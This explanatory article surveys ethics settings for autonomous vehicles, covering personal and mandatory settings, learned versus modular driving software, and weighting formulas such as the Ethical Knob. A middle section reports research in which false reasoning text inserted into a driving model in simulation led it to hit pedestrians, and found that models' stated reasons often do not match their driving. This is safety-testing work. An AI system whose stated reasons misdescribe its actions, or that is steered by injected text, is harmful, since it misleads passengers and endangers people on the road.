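# Ethics settings in autonomous vehicles

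## What is an ethics setting?

An ethics setting is a standing instruction about which values a self-driving car should protect when it cannot protect them all. People choose the instruction in advance, and the car's software applies it to whatever happens on the road.

Suppose a car has two such instructions, "take the scenic route" and "protect the passengers". On an ordinary day only the first makes a visible difference, as the car follows the coast instead of the motorway, arrives later and uses more energy. The second may never have any effect, because it matters only if a crash becomes unavoidable while the car can still steer or brake in a way that changes who is hurt most. The first is close to trivial and the second might determine who dies, yet they have the same form. Each names an aim without specifying the steering and braking needed to reach it. Each also sets a priority in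 advance. The first puts the view ahead of saving time and energy, and the second puts the safety of the passengers ahead of that of people outside the car.

Both examples come from *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap* (Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja, 2020), which defines ethics settings as "higher-order decision-making commands". (A responsibility gap arises when people could have controlled a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.) A higher-order command is an instruction about aims or priorities that governs many lower-level choices of route, speed, steering and braking. "Keep emissions low", for example, affects the car's choices at every junction of the trip and how hard it accelerates away from each one, whereas "Turn left at the next junction" is a lower-level instruction that applies only once. According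 to Soltanzadeh and colleagues, a person sets the higher-order commands, and the software takes them into account before it carries out any decision. The car is not meant to learn these commands or readjust them from experience.

The debate over ethics settings dates from 2014, when the philosopher Jason Millar argued that people should choose their own and the philosopher Patrick Lin called that a "terrible idea" (Nyholm, *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, 2018).

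### Preventing failure and managing it

Soltanzadeh and colleagues approach ethics settings through systems engineering. They treat a vehicle and its user as a single "user-vehicle system" within the much larger network of transport and road use, which also includes pedestrians and the police. The network works well when the people who use it are satisfied, and any undesirable event in it counts as a failure. This deliberately broad definition covers fatal crashes as well as delays, exhaust fumes, traffic noise and headlight glare.

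One way to deal with failure is to prevent it. For a car, this means durable parts, and sensors and control software that track the weather, the speed limit, the traffic lights and the movements of everyone nearby. Self-driving cars should help because they do not get drunk or tired, and they could tell each other where they are about to go. A human driver has to infer other drivers' intentions from the indicators and brake lights of nearby vehicles, while a connected car could also take account of a vehicle in its blind spot or far ahead in the queue.

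But some failures will happen however good the prevention is, and Soltanzadeh and colleagues argue that these do more damage in a system that has put everything into prevention, because trouble in one component can spread to the rest. So people also need to manage failure, which means deciding in advance what to protect once it is too late to prevent the failure altogether. Their example is the Australian bushfires that were burning as they wrote. A country that wants to withstand fires on that scale has to decide which of its features matter most, such as human lives, plant and animal species, power plants, telephone networks or sports stadiums, and then build its defences around them. Soltanzadeh and colleagues call a system resilient if it keeps its core features when parts of it fail. Engineers cannot list the core features by themselves, because the list is a ranking of values, so they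 want ethicists, sociologists and lawyers to help draw it up.

People may want the road network to be fair, to spare the environment, to kill as few people as possible and to hold wrongdoers to account. When something goes wrong, these aims often conflict. A car that is about to crash may be able to spare the people in front of it or the people inside it, but not both. Values can also conflict in ordinary driving, since a car that takes the longer and prettier road cannot also keep its carbon dioxide emissions to a minimum. Somebody therefore has to rank the values, and before that somebody has to decide who does the ranking. An ethics setting builds that ranking into the car. A car without one still protects some things at the expense of others, but according to Soltanzadeh and colleagues, the outcome then depends on algorithms that were not equipped for the purpose, and it may seem random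 to an onlooker.

This account relies heavily on its wide definition of failure, which is a little strained in marginal cases. Few people would call a dull but efficient motorway drive a failure. The definition lets a single idea cover both the scenic route and the fatal crash, but there is a risk of applying conclusions about one too readily to the other. Most people would think it obvious that they may choose their own route, but this is little help in deciding whether they may choose whom their car hits.

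### From emissions to unavoidable crashes

Most of the settings that Soltanzadeh and colleagues describe are what Millar calls low-stakes ethics settings, as opposed to high-stakes settings, which deal with life and death. One low-stakes setting has the car pick the route with the lowest greenhouse gas emissions. Others make it stop to let an animal cross the road, or slow down on a busy road to let a waiting vehicle join the traffic. Together, these settings affect every layer of driving: the choice of route, the general driving style, and the speed and acceleration at each moment. They inconvenience someone, usually by delaying the passengers a few minutes or trying the patience of the drivers behind.

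The high-stakes case is the unavoidable-crash dilemma, in which the car cannot avoid causing serious harm but can affect who suffers it. Soltanzadeh and colleagues imagine a car that can steer left and perhaps fall from a bridge, steer right into a group of cyclists, or continue straight into pedestrians who have stepped into the road without looking properly. In Millar's version, from Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), a child trips and falls in front of a narrow mountain tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the rock beside the entrance and kill its passenger. Both scenarios derive from the trolley problem, a family of philosophical thought experiments about whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley.

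Nyholm argues that crashes need to be planned for because even a very safe car will sometimes be unable to stop in time. Cars are heavy, travel fast and share the road with unpredictable people and animals. Handing control back to a human at the last second often doesn't help, because human reactions are too slow. Nyholm compares failing to plan for crashes to sending the *Titanic* out without lifeboats on the assumption that it could not sink.

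The outcomes in a trolley problem are known, but the person who writes or chooses an ethics setting knows neither which situation the car will meet nor exactly what each manoeuvre would lead to. "Protect the passengers" therefore has to work as a rule about risk, not as an instruction to hit the child at the tunnel. The rule gives danger to the people inside the car more weight than danger to others, across many situations that nobody has seen yet.

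### Who holds the control

Ethics settings are usually classified by who chooses them. An instruction to protect the passengers, for example, could come from the passengers themselves, the manufacturer or a government.

A personal ethics setting is one the user chooses and can change. Some writers call it customizable or adjustable. Soltanzadeh and colleagues would ideally let users change it for each trip, so that someone who normally keeps emissions down could choose the quickest route when they are late.

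A mandatory ethics setting is the same for all vehicles, and users cannot change it. Soltanzadeh and colleagues say manufacturers would program it in, possibly after consulting ethics committees or regulators. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* instead describes a setting that the state would choose and enforce.

Mixed arrangements fix some things and leave others open. Regulators could divide the settings by subject. Soltanzadeh and colleagues suggest that regulators forbid any control that would let users discriminate between other road users by race or gender, and they compare this to seat belt laws, which restrict users slightly to prevent severe harm. Nyholm raises the possibility of general limits on everyone's car, within which some people could be more altruistic than the rules require. Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, proposes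 mandated default settings that users could alter to a limited extent.

The remaining option is to have no ethics setting. Bracanović defines this narrowly, to mean that the car has no pre-programmed rule for choosing one human life over another. Such a car could still have an emissions setting, or one that makes it stop for deer. It would also still act in the last second before a crash, even if only by braking in a straight line, but it would have no rule about whose life comes first. Soltanzadeh and colleagues use the idea more broadly, for a car that has no higher-order commands of any kind and follows only its driving algorithms.

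These labels refer only to who chooses the setting, not to what they choose. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Bracanović assumes, for the sake of argument, that personal settings will mostly be selfish and that a mandatory setting will treat everyone impartially. That may turn out to be a good prediction, but it isn't part of the definitions. A user could tell the car to spare pedestrians at the passengers' expense, and a government could order every car to put its own passengers first.

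### Which cars could have one

How much an ethics setting can control depends on how much of the driving the car does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the standard six-level scale of driving automation. *Levels of Automation*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains the same scale for the public.

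| Level | Official name | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The human. The car may give warnings or step in for a moment in an emergency. |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The human. The system either steers or controls the speed. |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The human, who must watch the road throughout. The system steers and controls the speed. |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system. The human must take over on request. |
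| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, within limited service areas. |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, on all roads and in all conditions. |

The important difference for ethics settings is between level 2 and level 4. At level 2, the human supervisor is still the driver and is responsible for the vehicle, even if the car appears to be driving itself and the supervisor has stopped paying attention. This is because the levels describe the roles the human and the car are supposed to perform, regardless of how well they perform them. At levels 4 and 5, the people in the car are passengers. SAE International assigns the level to whichever feature is running, so the same car can be at level 2 on one stretch of road and at level 0 on the next.

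A level 2 car can have settings for its route and driving style, but the person at the wheel can overrule them at any time, and sometimes should. At levels 4 and 5, the car does not rely on a person to step in, so people have to specify beforehand what they want it to protect in an emergency. Soltanzadeh and colleagues therefore confine their argument to levels 4 and 5. They wrote in 2020 that no such vehicle had yet been introduced.

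Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now carries paying passengers in the United States with nobody at the wheel. Its service had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Earlier in 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The cars operate only inside set service areas, so they count as level 4 automation.

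Those areas can also shrink. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every market where it had offered them. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of the cars had driven into a construction zone, and that a day later another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. In the terms of Soltanzadeh and colleagues, these look like failures of prevention. Ranking passengers over pedestrians, or the reverse, seems unlikely to have kept the cars out of the construction zone.

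Tesla runs its own driverless taxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida and is now starting to sell a driverless car to private buyers. NHTSA's undated public guidance still lists level 4 and level 5 technologies as unavailable to consumers. The exception is the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla opened orders to invited customers on 13 November 2026. International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* reports that owners may use the car only inside the company's service areas in those two states. On 3 December, chief executive Elon Musk told shareholders that Tesla would sell "a few" that month. Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* reports that Tesla had not yet finished the software that owners need to free a stuck car, and that NHTSA is investigating how the company concluded that the Cybercab is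 street-legal.

A handful of cars hardly affects traffic, but it makes the philosophers' example more realistic. Millar wrote about a person in their own car, whereas a taxi passenger rides in someone else's. A Cybercab buyer will own the car and have no steering wheel to override it with.

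## How does a person's command differ from a choice the software has learned?

An ethics setting can work only if the driving software contains something for it to change. In some cars, engineers have set numbers for how strongly the car should avoid each bad outcome, and a new instruction changes one of those numbers. When software has learned to drive, its behaviour comes mainly from training on data such as recordings of human driving, and no single number represents the safety of cyclists or the patience of the passengers.

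Engineers build driving software in two main ways. A modular system is a chain of separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control, connected by hand-designed interfaces. In an end-to-end system, developers train networks together to turn sensor data directly into the car's movement. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, says the industry increasingly favours end-to-end systems because developers can improve the whole system at once by adding data, but that they remain fragile in rare and dangerous situations, where training examples are scarce.

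### One cyclist, two designs

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road, with a queue of traffic in the opposite lane. It can stay behind, squeeze past within its own lane, or cross the centre line if the oncoming traffic leaves a gap.

In a modular car, the perception software finds the cyclist in the sensor data and estimates their position and speed. The prediction software forecasts where the cyclist and the oncoming vehicles will be over the next few seconds. The trajectory planner then scores possible paths with a formula called a cost function and picks the path with the lowest score. The control software turns that path into steering, acceleration and braking.

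The value judgement is in the cost function, which might add one point for every second of delay and ten points for passing a cyclist with only a metre to spare. If staying behind would delay the passengers by eight seconds, the car waits, because eight is less than ten. If an engineer cuts the penalty to five points, the car squeezes past. The engineer may see this as tuning to stop the car dawdling, but has still decided that eight seconds of the passengers' time matter more than extra room for the cyclist. Anyone with access to the code can find the number and argue about it.

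Alpamayo-R1 handles the same road without such a formula. It is a vision-language-action model, which produces both text and movement. Its inputs are pictures from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a user's command or a navigation instruction. A language model first generates a short reason, such as moving left to give the cyclist more room. Another network then turns the images and the reason into a path of 64 points, which covers about six seconds of driving. The whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds. The gap that the car leaves depends on billions of network weights, and nobody can identify a single weight that sets how much the cyclist's safety counts.

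People still shaped that gap at several stages. The model starts by imitating recorded driving, so if the recorded drivers passed cyclists closely, the model will probably do the same. Annotators removed clips that showed illegal or unsafe driving, which required them to judge what counts as unsafe. They labelled the remaining clips with driving decisions from a fixed list, such as yielding, overtaking, or "nudging" sideways to gain clearance. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The model was rewarded for good reasoning (as graded by another AI model), for choosing a path that agreed with its reasoning, and for the quality of the path itself. Each stage reflects views about good driving, but none produces a ranking that an owner could read or change.

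Models of this kind are now moving into commercial vehicles. NVIDIA released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use in August 2026, and TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署* lists paths, chains of reasoning and driving intentions among the model's outputs. In October NVIDIA announced that Volvo Cars and the ride-hailing company Bolt were adopting its Alpamayo driving software. It also announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, part of an effort to run reasoning models within a vehicle's limits on computing power and response time. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) covers that effort.

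### Does the stated reasoning match the driving?

Several groups found in 2026 that the reason a car gives for an action is not a safe guide to what caused it. If a car outputs the words "slow down to give the cyclist room", a passenger cannot safely conclude that concern for the cyclist slowed it down.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) examined scenes in which a model's reasoning committed the car to moving left or right, and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. For AutoVLA, the text and the path agreed in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. For Alpamayo 1.5 they agreed in only 71 of 155, and for Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. The check may slightly understate the agreement for the Alpamayo models, because NVIDIA uses "nudge" to mean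 a temporary shift, and a car that does nudge left could be back where it started, or slightly to the right, by the end of the path.

Even perfect agreement between the text and the path would not show that the text influences the path, since both might depend on the same images. Manalu and colleagues therefore kept the images fixed, rewrote the reasoning and measured how far the path moved, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. With AutoVLA, deleting the text had a larger effect than reversing its meaning. The meaning did matter with Alpamayo 1.5, where swapping in a contrary decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres it moved when the researchers blanked the cameras. Blanking every camera is a drastic change, so a fifth is not negligible, but the images clearly have much more influence than the words.

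In *VLADriveBench* (2026), Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber's AV Labs found a similar gap between agreement and influence. They tested a model called ORION in a driving simulator, where its text and its driving usually agreed. They then inserted a piece of its reasoning that had accompanied braking at every step of a drive along an empty street. The inserted text shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 metres, but not because of what it meant. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres.

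Alpamayo 1.5 responded much more to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty street, text about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text describing the road as clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four, although it had always stopped without the false text. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the text made no difference.

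Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which text that controls the driving is useful as an explanation, but its mistakes cause driving mistakes, while text that doesn't control the driving is useless as an explanation. They also warn that their test probably exaggerated the text's influence, because the simulator's images differed from the real roads on which Alpamayo 1.5 had trained. Manalu and colleagues found a smaller effect using real recordings in the format for which NVIDIA built the model, so their result is probably a better guide to normal driving.

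Training the text and the path to agree only partly solves the problem. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved the consistency of reasoning and action by 37%. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo outputs from before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes, and found that the paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. It also points out that a model could produce reasoning that is perfectly consistent with its path and still compute the path in some other way. All these tests used models from before the Alpamayo 2 series, which may do better.

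### Is a learned choice random?

Soltanzadeh and colleagues argued in 2020 that a car without ethics settings may seem to act at random. Their argument conflates four different complaints: that the car's choices are unpredictable, unexplained, unintended or unchosen. An ethics setting does not resolve all of them.

A choice is unpredictable if nobody can tell in advance what the car will do. Alpamayo-R1 has some randomness because it builds each path from random noise. But learned driving software can also be very regular. If a car passes every cyclist with 80 centimetres to spare, test engineers can discover this by watching it, even if they don't know why the gap isn't 150 centimetres.

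Such a passing distance would be predictable but unexplained. A human driver who passes too close may not be able to say why either. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, accept that AI can make this problem worse, but they cite evidence from cognitive science that people have similar trouble knowing what they are doing and controlling it.

A choice is unintended if the makers wanted something else. It is hard to believe that anyone meant ORION to slow down in response to the word "depicts". But the makers might be quite happy with the 80-centimetre gap if they noticed it. The problem with the gap is that it is unchosen, meaning that it emerged from the training data and no person decided it was the right distance.

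Ethics settings mainly address the problem of a car having priorities that no person chose. They make the car more predictable only if the software follows them reliably, and they do little to explain how it makes decisions. A car could give priority to its passengers exactly as instructed, yet its decision process could be as hard to understand as it was without the setting.

Software without an ethics setting still has priorities. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a simulated car in what they call "standard" mode, a baseline with no explicit ethical considerations. Its reward formula gives 25 points for reaching the destination and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. Somebody picked those numbers, and giving the same penalty for hitting a pedestrian as for leaving the road is a rather strange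 ranking of values, even though nobody called it ethical. The 2020 argument is therefore weakest in its use of "random" and stronger in its claim that people should make these choices deliberately, knowing that they are choices about values.

### Can training instil a priority?

Li and Okhrin tried to instil better priorities with a system called EthicAR. It is a hybrid of the two designs. A trained network chooses the car's target speed and its sideways position on the road, and conventional software works out a smooth path and steers along it. The network learns from two signals. One is a reward for ordinary driving, and the other is a cost for putting people at risk, where risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm. Training looks for the behaviour that maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost D below a limit η. In practice it maximises

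reward − λ(D − η),

where λ is a penalty rate that rises while the car exceeds the limit. A lower limit makes for a more cautious car.

They trained separate versions with an ethical or a selfish cost function. The ethical one combines the average risk to everyone, the inequality between people's risks and the worst harm anyone might suffer. The selfish one counts only the risk to the car itself. They trained the software in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenarios that Waymo had recorded on real roads, and tested it on 75 others. The table gives the average risk scores, where lower is safer.

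| Version | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

The ethical version put other people at less risk than the selfish version at every limit, and it was also safer for its own passengers at two of the three limits. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving benefits everybody. This is plausible, since a car that keeps its distance from others is also less likely to be in a crash. But the selfish version may just have learned its task badly. The scores varied a lot between scenarios, and the selfish version protected itself better at the loosest limit.

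In one test scenario, a cyclist was on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The standard car tried to overtake and left an uncomfortably small gap, whereas EthicAR stayed behind. Two simplified versions of EthicAR, tested at the same cost limit, also tried to overtake. One lacked a memory of the preceding moments, and the other did not replay rare dangerous events more often during training. Across all 75 scenarios, the version without memory put other people at more risk after ethical training (0.213) than after selfish training (0.158) at the strictest limit. The same written priority can therefore produce quite different driving, depending on technical details unrelated to ethics.

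The experiment also left out much of what makes real driving difficult. It ran entirely in simulation and assumed that the car perceives its surroundings reliably. During training, the risk calculation used the actual future movements of pedestrians and cyclists, with some noise added. A real car could not know these movements.

EthicAR learned from a formula, whereas Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (*The Ethical Decision Head*, 2026) tried to teach a priority through human feedback. Their system takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. They built 200 scenarios, each described by 40 numbers, and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. A rulebook supplied the correct answers under two moral theories. The utilitarian answer is the action that injures the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer, based on a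 duty never to use a person as a mere means, is always to stay on course.

Two people with no training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. From these comparisons, a reward model learned to give each outcome a score R, such that the probability of a rater preferring outcome A to outcome B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

Raters are equally likely to pick either outcome when the scores are equal, and they pick A about 88% of the time when it leads by two points. The learned score made up 70% of the reward in training, and fixed safety rules made up the rest.

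With this feedback, the system gave the utilitarian answer in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When it instead trained directly on a reward that the researchers had written, accuracy peaked at 90.3%, though the two figures are not quite comparable because the higher one is the best point on a training curve. The Kantian version learned its task reliably, but the correct answer never changed, so this result is not evidence about Kantian ethics. Mbrice and colleagues used that version only to check that the training worked.

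In the utilitarian experiment, the system chose self-sacrifice over the fewest casualties in about half of the scenarios. Mbrice and colleagues argue that it had faithfully learned what the raters admired, but a taste for heroism doesn't obviously explain why, after human feedback, the system never swerved left. Swerving left was the correct utilitarian answer in half of the 200 scenarios, and the system did sometimes swerve right. They also report that the reward model had overfitted to noise in the ratings, which seems a simpler explanation. With only two raters, and no record of how consistently the graders applied the rulebook, the experiment can't establish which explanation is right. It does show that training a system on people's judgements may not produce the priority that anyone had in mind.

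In both experiments, the most successful training relied on a formula that a person had written. As in the modular car, the value judgement was a written number, but it was used during training instead of on the road. This complicates personal ethics settings. Li and Okhrin had to train their selfish and ethical cars separately, so an owner who wanted to switch between them for each trip would need a car that carried both trained systems, or one that had learned to change its behaviour on command.

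### Commands as inputs

Alpamayo-R1 can take a user's command as text. If a passenger types "leave cyclists plenty of room", the network processes the words along with the camera images, and the path it produces may or may not reflect them. In a modular car, the equivalent command changes the scores of the possible paths, and an engineer can work out by how much. With a learned driver, an engineer can only find out what a command does by measuring its effect. This also applies to a menu option, such as a Tesla speed profile, if a learned driver carries it out.

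The experiments on stated reasoning suggest a way to measure a command's effect. Testers could run the same scenes with and without the command, keep everything else fixed, and record the gap to the cyclist in centimetres. They should also try a paraphrase, since a command that works only in one exact wording would make a poor setting. Foutter and colleagues offer a strict standard for success. If someone overwrites the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the path should turn right, and the original images should not be able to restore the old plan. Testers would also need to look for side effects, because a car might give cyclists more room by moving closer to oncoming traffic.

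Route and comfort settings are fairly easy to check in this way, since every trip supplies data. A "protect the passengers" setting is much harder to check because crashes are rare. Most of the evidence would have to come from simulators, and the results for Alpamayo 1.5 show how unfamiliar images can distort those tests.

Developers can also put firm limits outside the learned driver. *Commit2Drive* (2026), a paper on making driving models keep to their stated decisions, notes that training can encourage a model's words and path to agree, but that guarantees come mainly from separate, rule-based software. Mercedes-Benz plans to combine Alpamayo with Halos, an NVIDIA safety system that adds checks to the carmaker's own, according to Infobae's *Nvidia desarrollará autos sin conductor de nivel 4 con Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Such a layer would suit a simple limit, like a minimum distance from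 cyclists. It is less suited to applying a priority between people, because it would have to predict and compare the possible crashes, which would make it a trajectory planner itself.

The Swedish trucking company Einride will first run Alpamayo in "shadow mode", in which the model makes decisions but does not control the truck. Einride will compare those decisions with those of its existing software and a human driver. CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks* reports that a live road evaluation should follow in the second half of 2027.

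## How can "protect the passengers" be written as a number?

The cost function in a modular car already contains numbers for delay and for passing too close to a cyclist. To add "protect the passengers", the obvious choice is a number for how much a passenger's life counts compared with the life of someone outside the car. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a control that lets the passenger set this number before the trip. The car then estimates the risks in a crash and applies the number to them.

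### Three positions

The simplest version of the knob has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, every life counts equally, so the car can choose the option that kills the fewest people. Contissa and colleagues apply these modes to three crashes in which the car can predict with certainty who will die.

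| Deaths if the car goes straight | Deaths if it swerves | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians | One passer-by | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |
| One pedestrian | The passenger | Swerves | Default or random choice | Goes straight |
| Several pedestrians | The passenger | Swerves | Swerves | Goes straight |

In the first crash, the passenger is safe either way, so the knob has no effect and the car kills as few people as it can. A human driver who stayed on course in that situation might have a legal justification, since many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let others die. Contissa and colleagues do not extend this justification to the car, because someone who decides in advance that it will go straight has chosen that outcome as deliberately as someone who decides that it will swerve.

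The altruistic and impartial modes differ only in the second crash, where one life is at stake on each side. Counting lives equally doesn't settle that case, so an impartial car needs a default or a random choice. If the default favours the passenger, the car will behave just like an egoistic one whenever the choice is between one passenger and one pedestrian. The altruistic and impartial modes differ more clearly when more people are on board. An altruistic car would sacrifice four passengers to save one pedestrian, whereas an impartial car would hit the pedestrian.

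Contissa and colleagues suggest that egoistic mode could also cover the passenger's family. They note that manufacturers could instead sell cars fixed in one mode, but a knob lets people change their minds, for example when they have a child on board.

### A continuous scale

A knob with three positions is enough only if the car knows who will die. A real car could at best estimate each person's risk. If it always put its passengers first, it would kill a pedestrian to spare a passenger a one-in-a-million chance of death. Contissa and colleagues therefore make the knob a continuous scale.

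Let x be the weight of a passenger's life and 1 − x the weight of the life of a third party, meaning anyone outside the car. An impartial passenger chooses x = 0.5, a complete altruist 0 and a complete egoist 1. At x = 0.6, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as a third party's (0.6 / 0.4). The car calculates each option's expected disutility by multiplying the weight of the life at risk by that person's probability of dying, then takes the option with the lower result.

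Suppose x is 0.6, swerving would kill the passenger with probability 0.5, and going straight would kill a pedestrian with probability 0.9. The two scores are

swerving: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

going straight: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The car swerves, even though the passenger has told it to favour the people inside. If the pedestrian's probability of dying were 0.7, going straight would score 0.28, and the car would go straight. An impartial car would still swerve, because its scores would be 0.25 for swerving and 0.35 for going straight. A mild preference for the passenger therefore changes the outcome only in the second case.

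A little algebra shows where the change happens. Let p be the passenger's probability of dying if the car swerves, and q the pedestrian's probability of dying if it goes straight. The two options score the same when xp = (1 − x)q, which rearranges to

x/(1 − x) = q/p.

The left side is how many times more the passenger's life counts than the pedestrian's. The right side is how many times greater the pedestrian's risk is than the passenger's. The car swerves if the right side is larger. In the example, the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much. In the first case, the pedestrian's risk is 1.8 times the passenger's, so the car swerves. In the second, it is 1.4 times the passenger's, so the car doesn't swerve.

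This equation could also help people choose a setting. Hardly anyone knows whether they value their life at 0.9 or 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they may have some idea of how much risk they would accept to save a stranger from certain death. When the pedestrian is certain to die (q = 1), the car swerves if the passenger's risk is below (1 − x)/x.

| Knob position x | Weight of passenger's life relative to pedestrian's | Highest risk to the passenger at which the car still saves a pedestrian from certain death |
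|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% |

The scale is very uneven. Turning the knob from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the relative weight of the passenger's life from 1 to 1.5, while the slightly smaller turn from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it from 9 to 99. Someone who nudges the knob near the top of its range might not realize how much they have changed the weight. A knob marked with the percentages in the last column would be easier to use honestly.

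Contissa and colleagues give two examples of extreme settings. In one, x is 0.95, swerving carries a 10% risk of killing the passenger, and going straight is certain to kill the pedestrian. Going straight scores lower than swerving (0.05 versus 0.095), so the car kills the pedestrian. It would have swerved at any setting below about 0.91. In the other, the passenger counts their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's, and the car kills a pedestrian to avoid a 2% risk to the passenger, even though swerving had a 98% chance of killing nobody.

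They doubt that the law would accept the first choice, and they leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow. In terms of the table, a legal maximum of x = 0.9 would require every passenger to accept a risk of up to 11% to save someone from certain death. Debating whether that risk is acceptable seems more useful than asking whether 0.9 is too selfish.

The knob works only as well as the car's estimates of p and q. With x at 0.6 and the passenger's risk at 0.5, the car changes its decision when the pedestrian's risk passes 0.75. If the true figure is 0.78 and the car estimates 0.72, it will go straight when the passenger's setting required it to swerve. Contissa and colleagues assume that the car has these probabilities, but in practice it would have to estimate them moments before a crash, from the speed, the angle of impact and what it can detect about the people involved.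 The difference between a setting of 0.60 and one of 0.62 may well be too small to matter next to errors of that size.

### Several people at risk

When more than two people are at risk, the car multiplies each action's score by the number of people that action endangers. Contissa and colleagues repeat the first example with four passengers in the car and two people in its path. Swerving now scores 0.30 × 4 = 1.20, and going straight scores 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, so the car goes straight.

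It would be easy to blame this on the selfish setting, but an impartial car would do the same. Swerving would kill two passengers on average (4 × 0.5), while going straight would kill 1.8 people outside the car (2 × 0.9). With n passengers and m third parties, the switching point becomes

x/(1 − x) = mq/(np).

Here the right side is 0.9, so the car would swerve only if x were below about 0.47, which is a slightly altruistic setting.

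The knob has no effect when everyone at risk is outside the car, because each option's score then contains the same factor, 1 − x. Turning the knob changes all the scores in proportion and leaves their order the same. The exception is x = 1, where every score is zero, so killing one pedestrian scores the same as killing ten. A car with a fully egoistic setting would need a separate rule for these crashes.

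For simplicity, Contissa and colleagues mostly assume that each option endangers either the passengers or the people outside, but not both. This assumption is easy to drop, because the car can add up the weighted risks to everyone under each option. The choice then depends on how much each person's risk changes between the options. Suppose that going straight in the first example also gave the passenger a 0.1 chance of dying, perhaps because a lorry is parked behind the pedestrian. Swerving would then add only 0.4 to the passenger's risk instead of 0.5. The car would swerve as long as the passenger's life counted less than 2.25 times as much as the pedestrian's, up from 1.8.

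Their main formula also counts only deaths, which is harder to fix. A car that used it would rate a crash that permanently disabled a cyclist as no worse than one that hurt nobody. To include injuries, somebody would have to decide how many broken legs are as bad as one death, which the passenger's choice of x does not determine.

### Two kinds of impartiality

With x at 0.5, the formula minimises the expected number of deaths. Utilitarians would generally approve, but there are other ways to treat people equally. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed one in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), based on the political philosopher John Rawls's work. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. He argued that they would choose rules that make the worst-off person as well off as possible.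 This is called the maximin rule because it maximises the minimum.

In Leben's algorithm, the car estimates each person's probability of survival under each possible action. It then picks the action whose lowest survival probability is highest. If two actions tie, the car compares their next-lowest probabilities, and so on. If they tie on every probability, it chooses between them at random.

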